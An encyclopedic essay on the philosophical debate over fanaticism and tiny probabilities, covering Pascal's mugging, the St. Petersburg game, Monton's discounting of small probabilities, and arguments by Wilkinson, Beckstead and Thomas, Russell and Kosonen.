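# Petra Kosonen and the Dispute over Fanaticism: Wilkinson, Beckstead, Thomas and Monton on Tiny Probabilities

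## Pascal's mugging and Monton's case for ignoring tiny probabilities

Fanaticism, in decision theory, is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any guaranteed modest good. The dispute over it arose because the standard theory of rational choice seems to recommend absurd gambles when probabilities are very small and stakes very large. Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism. Bradley Monton rejects it and holds that people should ignore very small probabilities. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that every way out of the problem has a serious drawback, and Petra Kosonen has worked out in detail what ignoring small probabilities would have to mean.

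### The stranger's offer

Most discussions start from Pascal's mugging, a case that Nick Bostrom published in 2009 after Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had discussed it informally. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's argument that one should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite. In Kosonen's version, from the introduction to her doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the "Seventh Dimension" if you hand over a small amount of money. He is almost certainly lying, and the question is whether you should pay him anyway.

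Decision theorists describe each of your options as a prospect, meaning a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. They then give every outcome a number, its utility, which measures how good it is compared with the alternatives. The expected utility of a prospect X is the sum of those utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o), summed over all outcomes o.

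On the standard theory, a rational agent chooses the prospect with the highest expected utility. Suppose that each happy day counts for one unit, that your money is worth one happy day to you, and that you give the stranger one chance in five quadrillion of telling the truth. He promises a thousand quadrillion (10^18) happy days, so paying him is worth about 200 days in expectation. Keeping the money is worth only one, so on this theory you should pay. If you trust him less, he can promise more, and as long as your utilities have no upper limit, some finite promise will be large enough.

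That last step is an example of fanaticism, the view that for any probability p above zero and any finite utility u, there is some utility U such that a probability p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain. Anyone who maximizes expected utility without an upper limit on utilities must accept this, since any U greater than u divided by p will do. Kosonen calls the view Probability Fanaticism and adds a matching claim about bad outcomes, that a tiny risk of something terrible enough is worse than any moderate harm for certain. Beckstead and Thomas call the view recklessness. Kosonen's later guest essay for the website utilitarianism.net, *Tiny probabilities of great value*, gives an example that doesn't involve magic. One charity saves one life for certain. Another offers a probability of 10^-26 of saving 10^27 lives, or ten lives in expectation, so someone who maximizes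 expected utility chooses the second charity and lets the one person die.

Some philosophers think the mugger's argument fails at the outset. Peter Baumann argues that your trust in the mugger should fall faster than his promises grow. Robin Hanson has suggested a reason why it might. In a world with very many people, hardly anybody can control the fates of all the others, so we should lower the probability of a claim to such power in proportion to the number of people. Kosonen replies that her mugger offers only to lengthen your own life, and it is less surprising that you should have a special influence over your own future. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) offer a different response within classical decision theory. Their "many muggers" response is modelled on the old objection to Pascal that there are many possible gods to bet on. Replies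 like these depend on how little anybody knows about the mugger, so they don't obviously carry over to a gamble whose odds everybody knows.

### A coin and an infinite sum

Such a gamble has existed since 1713, when the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described one in a letter to Pierre Rémond de Montmort. Bernoulli used a die. Gabriel Cramer simplified the game in 1728 to the tossing of a coin, and it is now known as the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If heads first comes on toss n, the result is 2^n happy lives: two lives for heads on the first toss, four on the second, eight on the third. The probability that heads first comes on toss n is 1/2^n. Each possible result therefore adds exactly one life to the expected value, and there are infinitely many of them:

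(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

So the maximizer should give up any finite number of lives for a single play, although three plays in four produce four lives or fewer. Jacob Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, makes the choice practical by comparing the creation of such a coin with a donation to an anti-malaria charity. The absurdity is just as plain when the prizes are money. A player who pays a million dollars to play for prizes of $2^n gets the money back only if the first nineteen tosses all land tails, which has a 1 in 524,288 chance of happening.

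The traditional answer is that money loses value as one gets more of it. Cramer assumed that wealth beyond 2^24 coins (about 16.8 million) gives no further pleasure, and found that the game, whose prizes start at one coin in his version, was then worth 13 coins. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a similar theory in 1738, in which the value of money keeps growing but ever more slowly. These theories resolve the paradox for the original coin prizes, but not for prizes that do not lose value in this way, as days of life perhaps do not. Karl Menger also showed in 1934 that making the prizes grow faster restores the paradox for any unbounded utility function.

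Objecting that no bank could honour the bet doesn't help much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson's observation that the paradox is contagious, because any nonzero probability that the game is genuine, multiplied by infinity, is still infinite. A mugger could therefore offer the St. Petersburg game. The sums needn't be infinite, since a game that stops after N tosses, and pays nothing if heads hasn't come up by then, has an expected value of exactly N, and N can be as large as one likes. Pruss (2023) argues along these lines that some finite version of the game would justify accepting a decade of torture in order to play. He takes this to support Monton's conclusion that we should neglect small probabilities.

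### What Monton proposes

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton argues that people who maximize expected utility will, with high probability, "needlessly end up" poor and on death's door in cases like the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging. He concludes that we should not be expected utility maximizers, and that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities involved.

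A maximizer will answer that one unlucky evening proves nothing and that the policy does best in the long run. By the strong law of large numbers, the average payoff from repeating a gamble converges to its expected utility with probability one as the number of plays goes to infinity. But nobody plays infinitely often, and over a long finite run the average is only very likely to be close to the expected utility. So the argument also needs the principle that one should adopt whichever policy is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best.

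Kosonen shows that this principle can count against maximizing. In her story, Satan offers Pascal the same coin toss every fifty years for a billion years. If the coin lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for the next fifty years. If it lands heads, Satan creates a vast number of happy planets. The coin is so biased that the chance of getting heads even once in twenty million tosses is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros), but the number of planets is large enough to outweigh the torture in expectation. Pascal accepts every time. Even over the full billion years, his policy will almost certainly be catastrophic, so anyone who trusts the long-run principle should tell him to refuse. I think this shows that the long run supports maximizing when wins and losses have time to even out, which they don't in Monton's cases.

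The other main defence of the theory relies on axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions can be represented as maximizing expected utility. One of the four, continuity, requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. But if the preferences also cover prospects like the St. Petersburg game, continuity forces utilities to have an upper limit. The theorem therefore doesn't support a maximizer who would pay the mugger at any odds for a big enough promise. It doesn't settle the original case either, because the limit could still be high enough to make a tiny chance of a thousand quadrillion days worth the money. Some philosophers reject fanaticism by accepting such a limit, which has drawbacks that Beckstead and Thomas have set out.

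Monton's policy treats a one-in-five-quadrillion chance as zero, so you keep your money however much the stranger offers. In the St. Petersburg game, the policy counts only the more probable prizes, which are finite in number and so have a finite sum. Nicholas J. J. Smith had defended a milder version in 2014, on which ignoring such probabilities is rationally permissible but not required. He argued that no norm of decision-making can demand infinite precision, so for each lottery there must be some margin around zero that an agent may disregard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that someone who chooses not to use this permission can still pay a fortune for the St. Petersburg game without being irrational. Monton's requirement avoids this problem, but it is harder to justify, since it implies that an agent who can easily take the small probabilities into account is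 wrong to do so.

### From Nicolaus Bernoulli to a threshold

Monton calls the policy Nicolausian discounting after Nicolas Bernoulli, who invented the St. Petersburg game and was the first to propose this solution to it. In February 1714, Bernoulli wrote to Montmort that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much one might win in them (*Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, translated by Richard Pulskamp, 2013). He applied the idea to ordinary lotteries too. He thought that when a lottery has one or two very large prizes and a great many tickets, a ticket is worth less than the prize money divided by the number of tickets.

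Fourteen years later Bernoulli used the same idea against Cramer. He wrote that a sensible man refuses to give 20 coins for the game because he is morally certain of losing, not because of how much pleasure he could get out of ten million coins. Bernoulli then tried to infer the probability that such a man ignores. The man regards any prize above 20 coins as impossible. In Cramer's version those prizes begin at 32 coins and together have a probability of 1/32, so he must be treating 1/32 as zero. On that basis Bernoulli valued the game at 2 coins. But the sum leaves out the prize of 16 coins, which also has a probability of 1/32 but which the man has no reason to think impossible, since it is below 20. In 1732 Bernoulli included it and got 2½, and he admitted that the reasoning was not very exact. Cramer saw an advantage in his own solution, because he could ask himself how much wealth he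 had any use for but could never settle at what point a probability becomes zero.

Later writers did try to settle it. The table gives their thresholds and the value the St. Petersburg game with prizes of $2^n would have if one ignored every prize less probable than each threshold.

| | Threshold | Approximate value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | $17 |
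| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | $50 |

The Comte de Buffon took his figure from mortality tables. He reasoned that a healthy man of fifty-six ignores the chance that he will die within the next twenty-four hours, although the odds against it are only 10,189 to 1. Condorcet's number is the difference between a man's risk of dying within a day at forty-seven and at thirty-seven, which he thought would worry nobody.

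Both arguments start from what people in fact ignore, and they need a further premise to reach a conclusion about what people ought to ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises this objection against Buffon. The further premise is doubtful even in Buffon's own example. A man of fifty-six who dismisses the risk of dying that day, every morning for a year, has dismissed a chance of about 3.5 per cent of dying within the year, and many sensible men of his age take that risk seriously enough to buy life insurance.

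Monton's threshold is many orders of magnitude lower, between the chance of fifty tails in a row and the chance of fifty-one. In Kosonen's words, he takes the threshold to be "subjective within reason", so it need not be the same for everybody. He therefore doesn't have to derive one exact figure from the nature of rationality, which would be hopeless. But it also means that two reasonable people who agree about every fact and every value can disagree about whether to pay the mugger and have no further arguments to offer each other.

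### Just above the line

Beckstead and Thomas's objection applies wherever the threshold is set. Suppose it is just below 1 in 2 quadrillion and utilities have no upper limit. Then however great a good you could have for certain, a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of some larger finite good is better. For example, Monton's agent should give up a certain ten billion years of happy life for a 1 in a quadrillion chance of somewhat more than 10^25 years, and will then almost certainly get nothing. The mugger can also exploit this. If you had thought the chance that he would keep his promise was 1 in a quadrillion instead of 1 in 5 quadrillion, it would be above the threshold, and you should hand over your money.

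Strictly speaking, Monton is not a fanatic, because fanaticism is defined to cover every probability above zero and he makes an exception for the smallest. But people object to the mugging because the victim gives up something certain for a tiny chance, and one in a quadrillion, which Monton's threshold does not exclude, is tiny by anyone's standards. Raising the threshold to Buffon's figure would rule out that trade, but it would also commit the agent to ignoring a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing a million people. Kosonen concludes that no threshold seems to rule out all the objectionable choices and only those.

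One reply, which Beckstead and Thomas themselves consider, is that the threshold may be vague, like the line between a heap and a few grains of sand. Bernoulli wrote in 1728 that the limits of small probabilities "have a certain latitude" and that it would be odd to count 1/100 as nothing while counting 1/99. Vagueness seems especially natural for the mugging. The think tank Rethink Priorities, in *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, notes that the standard examples mix low objective chances, such as those of a fair coin, with low subjective ones, and that nobody can say whether their trust in a stranger's magic is nearer to one in a quadrillion or one in five.

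Kosonen grants only that vagueness might mitigate the problem somewhat, and that seems right to me. It removes the need to defend an exact boundary, but at probabilities clearly above the vague region, an agent with unlimited utilities still gives up any certain good for a large enough prize. Discounting also has trouble with lotteries that consist entirely of improbable outcomes, none of which one should ignore. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (*Analysis*, 2023) argues that one way of separating the harmless lotteries from the troublesome ones brings the fanatical verdicts back.

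### Kosonen's place in the debate

Kosonen submitted her thesis at Oxford in July 2022. Her supervisors were Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, so the work that takes discounting most seriously was overseen by a co-author of the threshold objection, Thomas. The thesis consists of six independent papers. Two concern expected utility theory, including the problem that limits on utility create for anyone who thinks that what is better for everybody is better overall. The other four concern discounting: how it helps against an unwelcome result in population ethics, which form of it is most plausible, whether others can exploit a discounter through a series of trades, and whether it undermines longtermism, the view that the far future matters most in our most important decisions (she argues that it does not). She published papers on the subject between 2021 and 2024. In her guest essay, *Tiny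 probabilities of great value*, she treats the debate over fanaticism as inconclusive. She derives fanaticism from several principles that are hard to deny, then shows that many of those principles contradict one another or imply that fanaticism is false.

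## The devil's offers and the distant planet: the arguments for fanaticism

The main arguments for fanaticism don't assume expected utility theory, so giving up that theory isn't enough to answer them. They start from principles that look harmless, for example that it is worth accepting a very slightly smaller chance of success to get something vastly better.

### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999^2, or about 0.998, and you accept again. Every further offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years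 whose chance of working is below 1 in 10^21, and you die that night. Stopping after ten trades would have given you a 99 per cent chance of ten billion years.

Taking all of the trades seems reckless, but it is hard to say which one was the mistake. Each made the prize ten times bigger and reduced its probability by only a tenth of a per cent, so refusing any of them seems timid.

The problem doesn't depend on these numbers. A ranking of prospects is timid if, however strictly we define a slight decrease in probability, there is some payoff and some slight decrease in its probability that no larger finite payoff can make up for. If a ranking is not timid, we can start with any certain good and lower the probability in slight steps, raising the payoff enough each time to make the new prospect better than the last. A finite number of steps takes us from certainty to any probability above zero.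 If "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the final prospect is better than the certain good we started with, which makes the ranking fanatical. So every ranking must be fanatical, timid or non-transitive.

Some philosophers, notably Larry Temkin, deny transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to follow them, but they think it would be reasonable to become more confident that transitivity is false in response to the problems with fanaticism and timidity.

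### The price of refusing and the price of accepting

The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility, so that near the limit even ten times as many happy years add almost nothing. Kosonen objects in *Tiny probabilities of great value* that a very high limit can still lead to choices that seem fanatical, as it can with the mugger's offer.

A limit low enough to justify refusing the devil's offers can also make a tiny harm outweigh an enormous benefit. Suppose that ten billion years of happy life would take you extremely close to the limit, and that you must choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives you ten billion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives you 10^80 happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. On this theory you may have to choose the first bet, because the extra second of misery counts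 for more than all the extra happy years.

Timidity leads to odd results even without such a limit. Suppose you have a one in ten chance of being able to carry out a rescue that saves 1,000 people. Someone now changes the rescue so that it saves 10,000 people, except that 1 per cent of the time a fault occurs and it saves 999. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the rescue saves 10^1003 people, or nobody if the fault occurs, and the probability of saving anyone has fallen from 0.1 to 0.099. Anyone who thinks that no number of lives could make up for that fall has to say that at least one of the thousand changes was not an improvement.

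Fanatics have difficulties too. They must accept that some gambles are better than any of their possible outcomes. Take any payoff x0 and find an x1 so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x0 for certain. Then find an x2 such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x1 for certain, and so on. Fanaticism guarantees that these payoffs exist. A gamble that gives x1 with probability 1/2, x2 with probability 1/4, x3 with probability 1/8 and so on is then better than any of the x's. But it seems obvious that a prospect that is better than every possible outcome of a gamble is better than the gamble. By that principle, this gamble would be better than itself.

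Fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas describe descendants of ours who must divide their resources between building an excellent but finite utopia and looking for a way to create infinite value. The search is hopeless, and they are almost certain of that. If they are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on it anyway, and they will continue unless they become completely certain that it is hopeless.

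Rejecting fanaticism may not be enough to avoid it. Suppose you are unsure which theory of value is true, you maximize expected utility under this uncertainty too, and you accept the theories' verdict whenever they all agree. Your utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one of those functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so even the slightest confidence in a fanatical theory makes you a fanatic. This might be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently.

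Beckstead and Thomas do not choose a winner. They find all three options "deeply unpalatable" and conclude that we are left with a paradox.

### A planet that nobody can affect

Another problem with timidity has become an argument for fanaticism in its own right. If there is a limit to how good the world can be, then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might add almost no value, just because life went very well in remote galaxies long ago. This violates separability, the principle that what happens in distant places we cannot affect makes no difference to which of our options is better.

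Suppose you can choose Safe, which creates one happy life for certain, or Risky, which creates 101 happy lives with probability 0.01 and otherwise none. There is also a distant planet that you cannot affect. With probability 0.01 it will have no happy lives, exactly when Risky pays off. Otherwise it will have from 1 to 100 happy lives, each number with probability 0.0099. Assume that only the total number of happy lives matters, not where people live.

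Choosing Safe adds one life to however many the planet has. Choosing Risky brings the total to 101 if the planet has nobody, and otherwise adds no lives.

| Total happy lives | Probability with Safe | Probability with Risky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| Each number from 2 to 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 101 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

The only difference is that Risky moves a probability of 0.0001 from the worst total to the best. Risky plus the planet is therefore at least as likely as Safe plus the planet to reach any given total, and more likely to reach each total from 2 to 101. This means it stochastically dominates Safe plus the planet, and almost everyone agrees that a dominating prospect is better. By separability, the planet cannot affect which of your own options is better, so Risky is better than Safe even without the planet.

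The same construction works for any probability p, including those far smaller than 1 per cent. The planet has n possible populations besides zero, each with probability (1 − p)/n, where n is large enough to make this smaller than p. The prize in Risky must then be n + 1 lives. For a one in a million chance, n can be a million and the prize 1,000,001 lives. If Safe gives more than one life, the planet's populations must go up in steps of that size. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, proves the result in a form that doesn't depend on counting lives. The smallest prize that works is always just above the safe good divided by p. Someone who maximized expected value would require the same prize, although the argument doesn't use averages.

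### Wilkinson's four arguments

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) begins with a donor who could spend $2,000 on saving one person from malaria or on research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson's intuition favours the malaria charity, but he gives it little weight because people are bad at judging small probabilities. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

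He first gives a version of the devil's offers, with lives saved instead of years of life, and admits that some readers would rather refuse one of the trades than accept fanaticism. He aims his other three arguments at those readers.

One of them is a dilemma about choices that have the same structure. Suppose you would not give up 1,000 lives for a one in a million chance of saving any number of people. You might still give up one life for a one in a million chance of saving ten million. But multiplying the numbers of lives by 1,000 gives a choice between 1,000 lives for certain and a one in a million chance of saving ten billion, and you refuse that chance although only the scale has changed. If instead you would not give up even the smallest good for a one in a million chance of anything, at least one of the devil's trades must not be worth taking, however large the prize. There must be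 two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than the most trivial benefit at the higher one.

Wilkinson finds both results absurd. The sharp break is a problem for Monton, because his threshold creates one. People who put a limit on utility can more easily accept that the ranking changes with scale. Wilkinson argues that when the numbers measure moral value itself, an extra unit cannot be worth less than the one before. That is true by definition, but it doesn't settle how much risk we should take to get another unit.

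The Egyptology objection comes from population ethics, where critics used it against the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. On that view, whether it would be good to have a child depends on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism has a similar problem. They may hold that facts about ancient Egypt can change which of our options is better, even though we can't affect those facts. If they deny this, our uncertainty about those facts can still change which option is better.

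This last step relies on stochastic dominance, as the planet case does, but the background is different. The planet was empty exactly when Risky paid off, so Risky worked like an insurance policy. In Wilkinson's case, what happened in Egypt is independent of whether the gamble succeeds. To get dominance without the correlation, he needs very wide uncertainty about the past, in which extremely good and extremely bad histories remain fairly probable. A normal distribution's tails are too thin for this, but a wide enough Cauchy distribution works because its tails are so heavy that it has no average. Wilkinson concedes that we may know enough about ancient Egypt to rule out this kind of uncertainty, which makes the problem less severe.

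His last argument, the Indology objection, concerns the Indus Valley civilization of 3300 to 1300 BCE, about which we know even less. Suppose your uncertainty about how well life went there makes the risky option better than the safe one, but you also think that a known past makes no difference to your choice. You could spend years on archaeology and find out exactly how well life went. You can already predict that, whatever you discover, you will conclude that the risky option is no better. But until you have done the research, you must keep ranking it higher. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational and "far more absurd" than fanaticism.

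### Two coins and a money pump

Kosonen takes her main replies from Russell, who shows that fanatics can't keep all of these principles either. The St. Petersburg game has prizes of 2^n happy lives, and a reduced version gives one life fewer in every case. The original game is obviously better. So if separability holds without exception, having the original game both on Earth and on the distant planet must be better than having the reduced game in both places.

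But suppose that the games share their coins. Repeated tosses of a dime decide both original games, which always have the same result. The reduced games also use a single toss of a penny. If the penny lands heads, the reduced game on Earth gives one life, and the one on the planet gives twice the original prize minus one. If it lands tails, the two places swap. Each reduced game then has the right odds, with a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven and so on. If the dime first lands heads on toss n, together they give

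1 + (2 × 2^n − 1) = 2 × 2^n lives,

which is exactly what the two original games give together. So the original pair is no better after all, and full separability contradicts stochastic dominance.

One could limit separability to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, which is all that the planet case requires. Russell agrees that this is consistent, but he asks what would justify it. People accept separability because distant events seem irrelevant to our choices, and that reason doesn't depend on how many outcomes a prospect has.

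The Indology objection has a more serious problem, because fanatics do what Wilkinson criticizes. Suppose a second version of a game gives one more life than the original in every case. The second version is better, but any result it could have is finite, and a fanatic would swap any finite number of lives for a chance to play the original. So fanatics also know in advance that they will change their minds, whatever they learn.

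A trader can exploit this with a money pump, a series of choices in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a fanatic owns the improved game and knows that once she has seen its result, whatever it is, she will accept an offer to exchange it for the original game for $100. So she pays $50 now to make the exchange impossible, although she could have kept the improved game for free by turning down every offer. People who discount small probabilities face money pumps too. The fanatic's pump works only with games that have infinitely many possible results, and Kosonen notes that it is debatable how much we can learn from such games about finite cases.

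### Repairs and a middle position

According to *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Wilkinson answered in 2024 by limiting separability to prospects that are probabilistically independent of what happens far away. Russell's games depend on the same dime, so the limited principle doesn't apply to them and no contradiction follows. The planet case no longer works either, since the planet's fate depends on the same chance as Risky. But the limited principle still leads to fanaticism when combined with stochastic dominance and the independent background of the Egyptology objection. One possible justification for the limit is that it lets us keep dominance and some form of separability. It also seems less arbitrary than a limit on the number of outcomes. And when a gamble pays off exactly when things go badly elsewhere, what happens elsewhere isn't obviously irrelevant.

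Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* argues for fanaticism without appealing to distant places. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. Your boat will certainly reach the small island, but it has only a 1 in 3 chance of reaching the large one. Suppose nobody knows who is on which island. If you head for the small island, each of the five people has a 1 in 5 chance of rescue. If you head for the large one, each has a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance, which is higher. Heading for the large island is therefore better for everyone, and learning who is on which island shouldn't change which choice is better if all lives count equally. The argument works for any probability, however small, provided that the large island has enough people on it.

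Even people who ignore small probabilities would presumably want the higher of two tiny chances of being rescued, so they can't easily dismiss this argument. But its premises contradict each other when infinitely many people might exist. Kowalczyk replies that there may be no fact about which premise we should then give up, and that fanaticism about rescues is true whichever we choose. He compares this to counting. There seem to be fewer square numbers than whole numbers, yet we can pair them off one to one, and this doesn't make us doubt how we compare finite collections.

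In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) points out that most real decisions don't involve giving up a guaranteed good for a long shot. A voter, for example, slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. Tarsney argues that if we object to fanatical reasoning, we should also object to it here, and hold that some guaranteed benefit always outweighs a small enough shift in probability, however much is at stake.

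That view leads to circular preferences. Suppose you would always accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing any number of happy years in exchange for one extra year for certain. There are 1,000 equally likely ways things could go, and you start with 1,001 years in each. Each trade adds a year to all of them, then takes 1,001 years away from one, a different one each time. You accept every trade, and after a thousand you have 1,000 years for certain instead of the 1,001 you started with. To keep the view, one has to accept circular preferences, deny that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one, or claim that some outcomes are so good that nothing could improve on them.

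Tarsney does not conclude that fanaticism is true. He suggests that rationality may allow us to have no preference in such cases, as long as we treat each choice as settling our preferences from then on. You could then accept 999 of the trades but would have to refuse the last one, because it would leave you with less for certain than you had at the start. This is consistent but doesn't protect you from much, since by that point you would have a 99.9 per cent chance of getting only 999 years and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 2,000. Tarsney accepts that going this far might be unreasonable, though he doesn't think it is obviously irrational.

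## A lottery in two stages: Kosonen's versions of discounting and their faults

Monton did not specify exactly how to ignore small probabilities, and apologized for having no finished decision theory. In her thesis, Kosonen turns his proposal into a series of precise rules and tests each one on small gambles. The simpler rules sometimes favour one option over another that is certain to turn out at least as well. The better rules avoid this, but people who follow them can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

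### Crossing out outcomes

Under naive discounting, the simplest rule, you ignore every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and choose the prospect with the highest expected utility.

The result depends on how finely you describe the outcomes. "The coin lands heads" has a probability of one half, but "the coin lands heads on exactly this spot" has a tiny one. If you describe every outcome in that much detail, they all fall below the threshold and you ignore them all. Kosonen's remedy is to count two outcomes as the same unless you prefer one to the other. This works for most gambles, but not for a perfectly sharp dart that could hit any point on a board where every point carries a different prize. Each point has a probability of zero, so you would have to ignore every possible result, and lowering the threshold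 doesn't help.

Naive discounting also fails in a much more ordinary case. Suppose someone offers you a free ticket whose chance of winning a million dollars is just below your threshold. Under this rule, the ticket is no better than no ticket, even though it can't leave you worse off and might make you rich. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one.

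An obvious repair is to let the ignored outcomes break ties, which Kosonen calls lexical discounting. You would then take the free ticket. To show that this isn't enough, she sets the threshold at an unrealistic 3 per cent and compares two gambles, Plain and Improved, on a random number from 1 to 100. Plain pays $10 on the numbers 1 to 50, $100 on 51 and nothing on the rest. Improved is the same except that it pays $100 instead of $10 on 50, so it is obviously better. But the probability of winning $100 is below the threshold in both gambles, and ignoring that prize removes 1 per cent of the probability from Plain and 2 per cent from Improved. After rescaling, Plain is worth 0.50/0.99 × $10, or about $5.05, and Improved is worth 0.49/0.98 × $10, or $5.00. Because these values aren't tied, the tie-breaker doesn't apply, and lexical discounting ranks Plain above Improved.

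### Crossing out states of the world

You could instead ignore improbable states of the world. In this example the states are the possible results of the draw, so you would ignore the numbers 50 and 51 for both gambles. The gambles are then tied, and the tie-breaker favours Improved.

This rule, state discounting, needs some way of grouping the results, since every single number from 1 to 100 is improbable. Kosonen puts two numbers in the same state if every option under comparison pays the same on both. The grouping then depends on which options you are comparing, and this can make your preferences go round in a circle. Suppose you ignore any state with a probability below 2 per cent, and the options are these:

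| Number drawn | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3 to 100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

When you compare X with Y, the numbers 1 and 2 form one state. Its probability of 2 per cent is just high enough to count, so X is worth $20 and beats Y. When you compare Y with Z, the number 1 is a state of its own. You ignore it, and Y's $10 beats Z's $1. When you compare Z with X, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states. You ignore both, and Z's $1 beats X's $0. So X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X.

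You can avoid the circle by grouping the numbers once for the whole menu, and Y then ranks best. But if Z is removed, the numbers 1 and 2 merge again and X becomes better than Y, although nothing about X or Y has changed. Another variant compares each option separately with doing nothing, so the ranking no longer depends on the menu, but Plain again ranks above Improved.

### Trimming the tails

Tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas also discuss, avoids these faults. You rank a prospect's outcomes from worst to best, remove a threshold's worth of probability from each end, and rescale what is left. Ordinary expected utility breaks any ties.

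Because you always remove the same amount of probability, it doesn't matter how finely you describe the outcomes. The dart isn't a problem either, since you drop only the best and worst parts of the board. The rule also ranks Plain and Improved correctly. With a 3 per cent threshold, you remove the $100 prize and two percentage points of the $10 prize from the top of Plain, and the $100 prize and one point of the $10 prize from the top of Improved. Each then has a 48 per cent chance of $10 and a 46 per cent chance of nothing, which is worth about $5.11 after rescaling, so Improved wins on the tie-breaker.

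One weakness is that the tails depend on everything that might happen to you, not only on the gamble in question. If someone thinks she has a realistic chance of going to heaven, which would be better than the mugger's thousand quadrillion days, then the mugger's prize is not in the top tail. She must therefore count it, and she should pay him if he promises enough.

She could avoid this by considering only gains and losses relative to a baseline. But then uncertainty about the rest of the world no longer affects her choices, and Wilkinson's results imply that anyone who rejects fanaticism while ignoring that uncertainty must sometimes violate stochastic dominance. Kosonen makes this point about stochastic discounting, which is closely related to tail discounting but caps the value of extreme outcomes instead of removing them.

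### A swap you could decline

The most serious problem arises when a gamble takes place in stages. The following case illustrates Kosonen's argument but is not one of her own examples.

Suppose you ignore probabilities below 1 in a million, and you hold ticket B in a two-stage lottery. You have a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the first stage, and if you fail you get nothing. If you pass, you can keep ticket B, which saves one life for certain, or swap it at no cost for ticket A, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a billion lives.

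| | Lives saved | Chance before stage one | Chance after passing stage one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ticket B | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Certain |

After you pass the first stage, A is clearly better, because it saves about 99,000 lives in expectation even if you trim a millionth of the probability from the top. Before the first stage, A's chance of success is only 1 in 10 million, so you ignore it, and B is better.

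Suppose that, before the first stage, someone offers to make the swap impossible for a small fee. You know that if you refuse and then pass, you will swap. So refusing amounts to choosing A, which at this point is worth nothing to you, and paying gets you B. You will therefore pay any fee worth less than about a thousandth of a life. But if you had refused to pay and then declined the swap, you would have got the same result as paying, whether you passed or failed, and kept the fee.

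Johan Gustafsson's definition in *Money-Pump Arguments* requires the victims of a money pump to know in advance what choices they will face, and here you do. Unlike the pump against fanatics, this one needs only a few possible outcomes. A lower threshold doesn't protect you either. With Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, the first stage can be a fair coin toss, and ticket A can have a 1 in 1.5 quadrillion chance of a large enough prize. Before the toss, its chance is 1 in 3 quadrillion, so you ignore it and would pay up to about half of what B is worth.

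This violates Independence, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Independence requires that if X is better than Y, then a gamble that gives X with some probability and otherwise Z is better than one that gives Y with the same probability and otherwise Z. Here A is better than B, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of A is worse than a 1 in 1,000 chance of B. Any rule with a threshold can violate Independence in this way, because putting a gamble inside another gamble makes its probabilities smaller.

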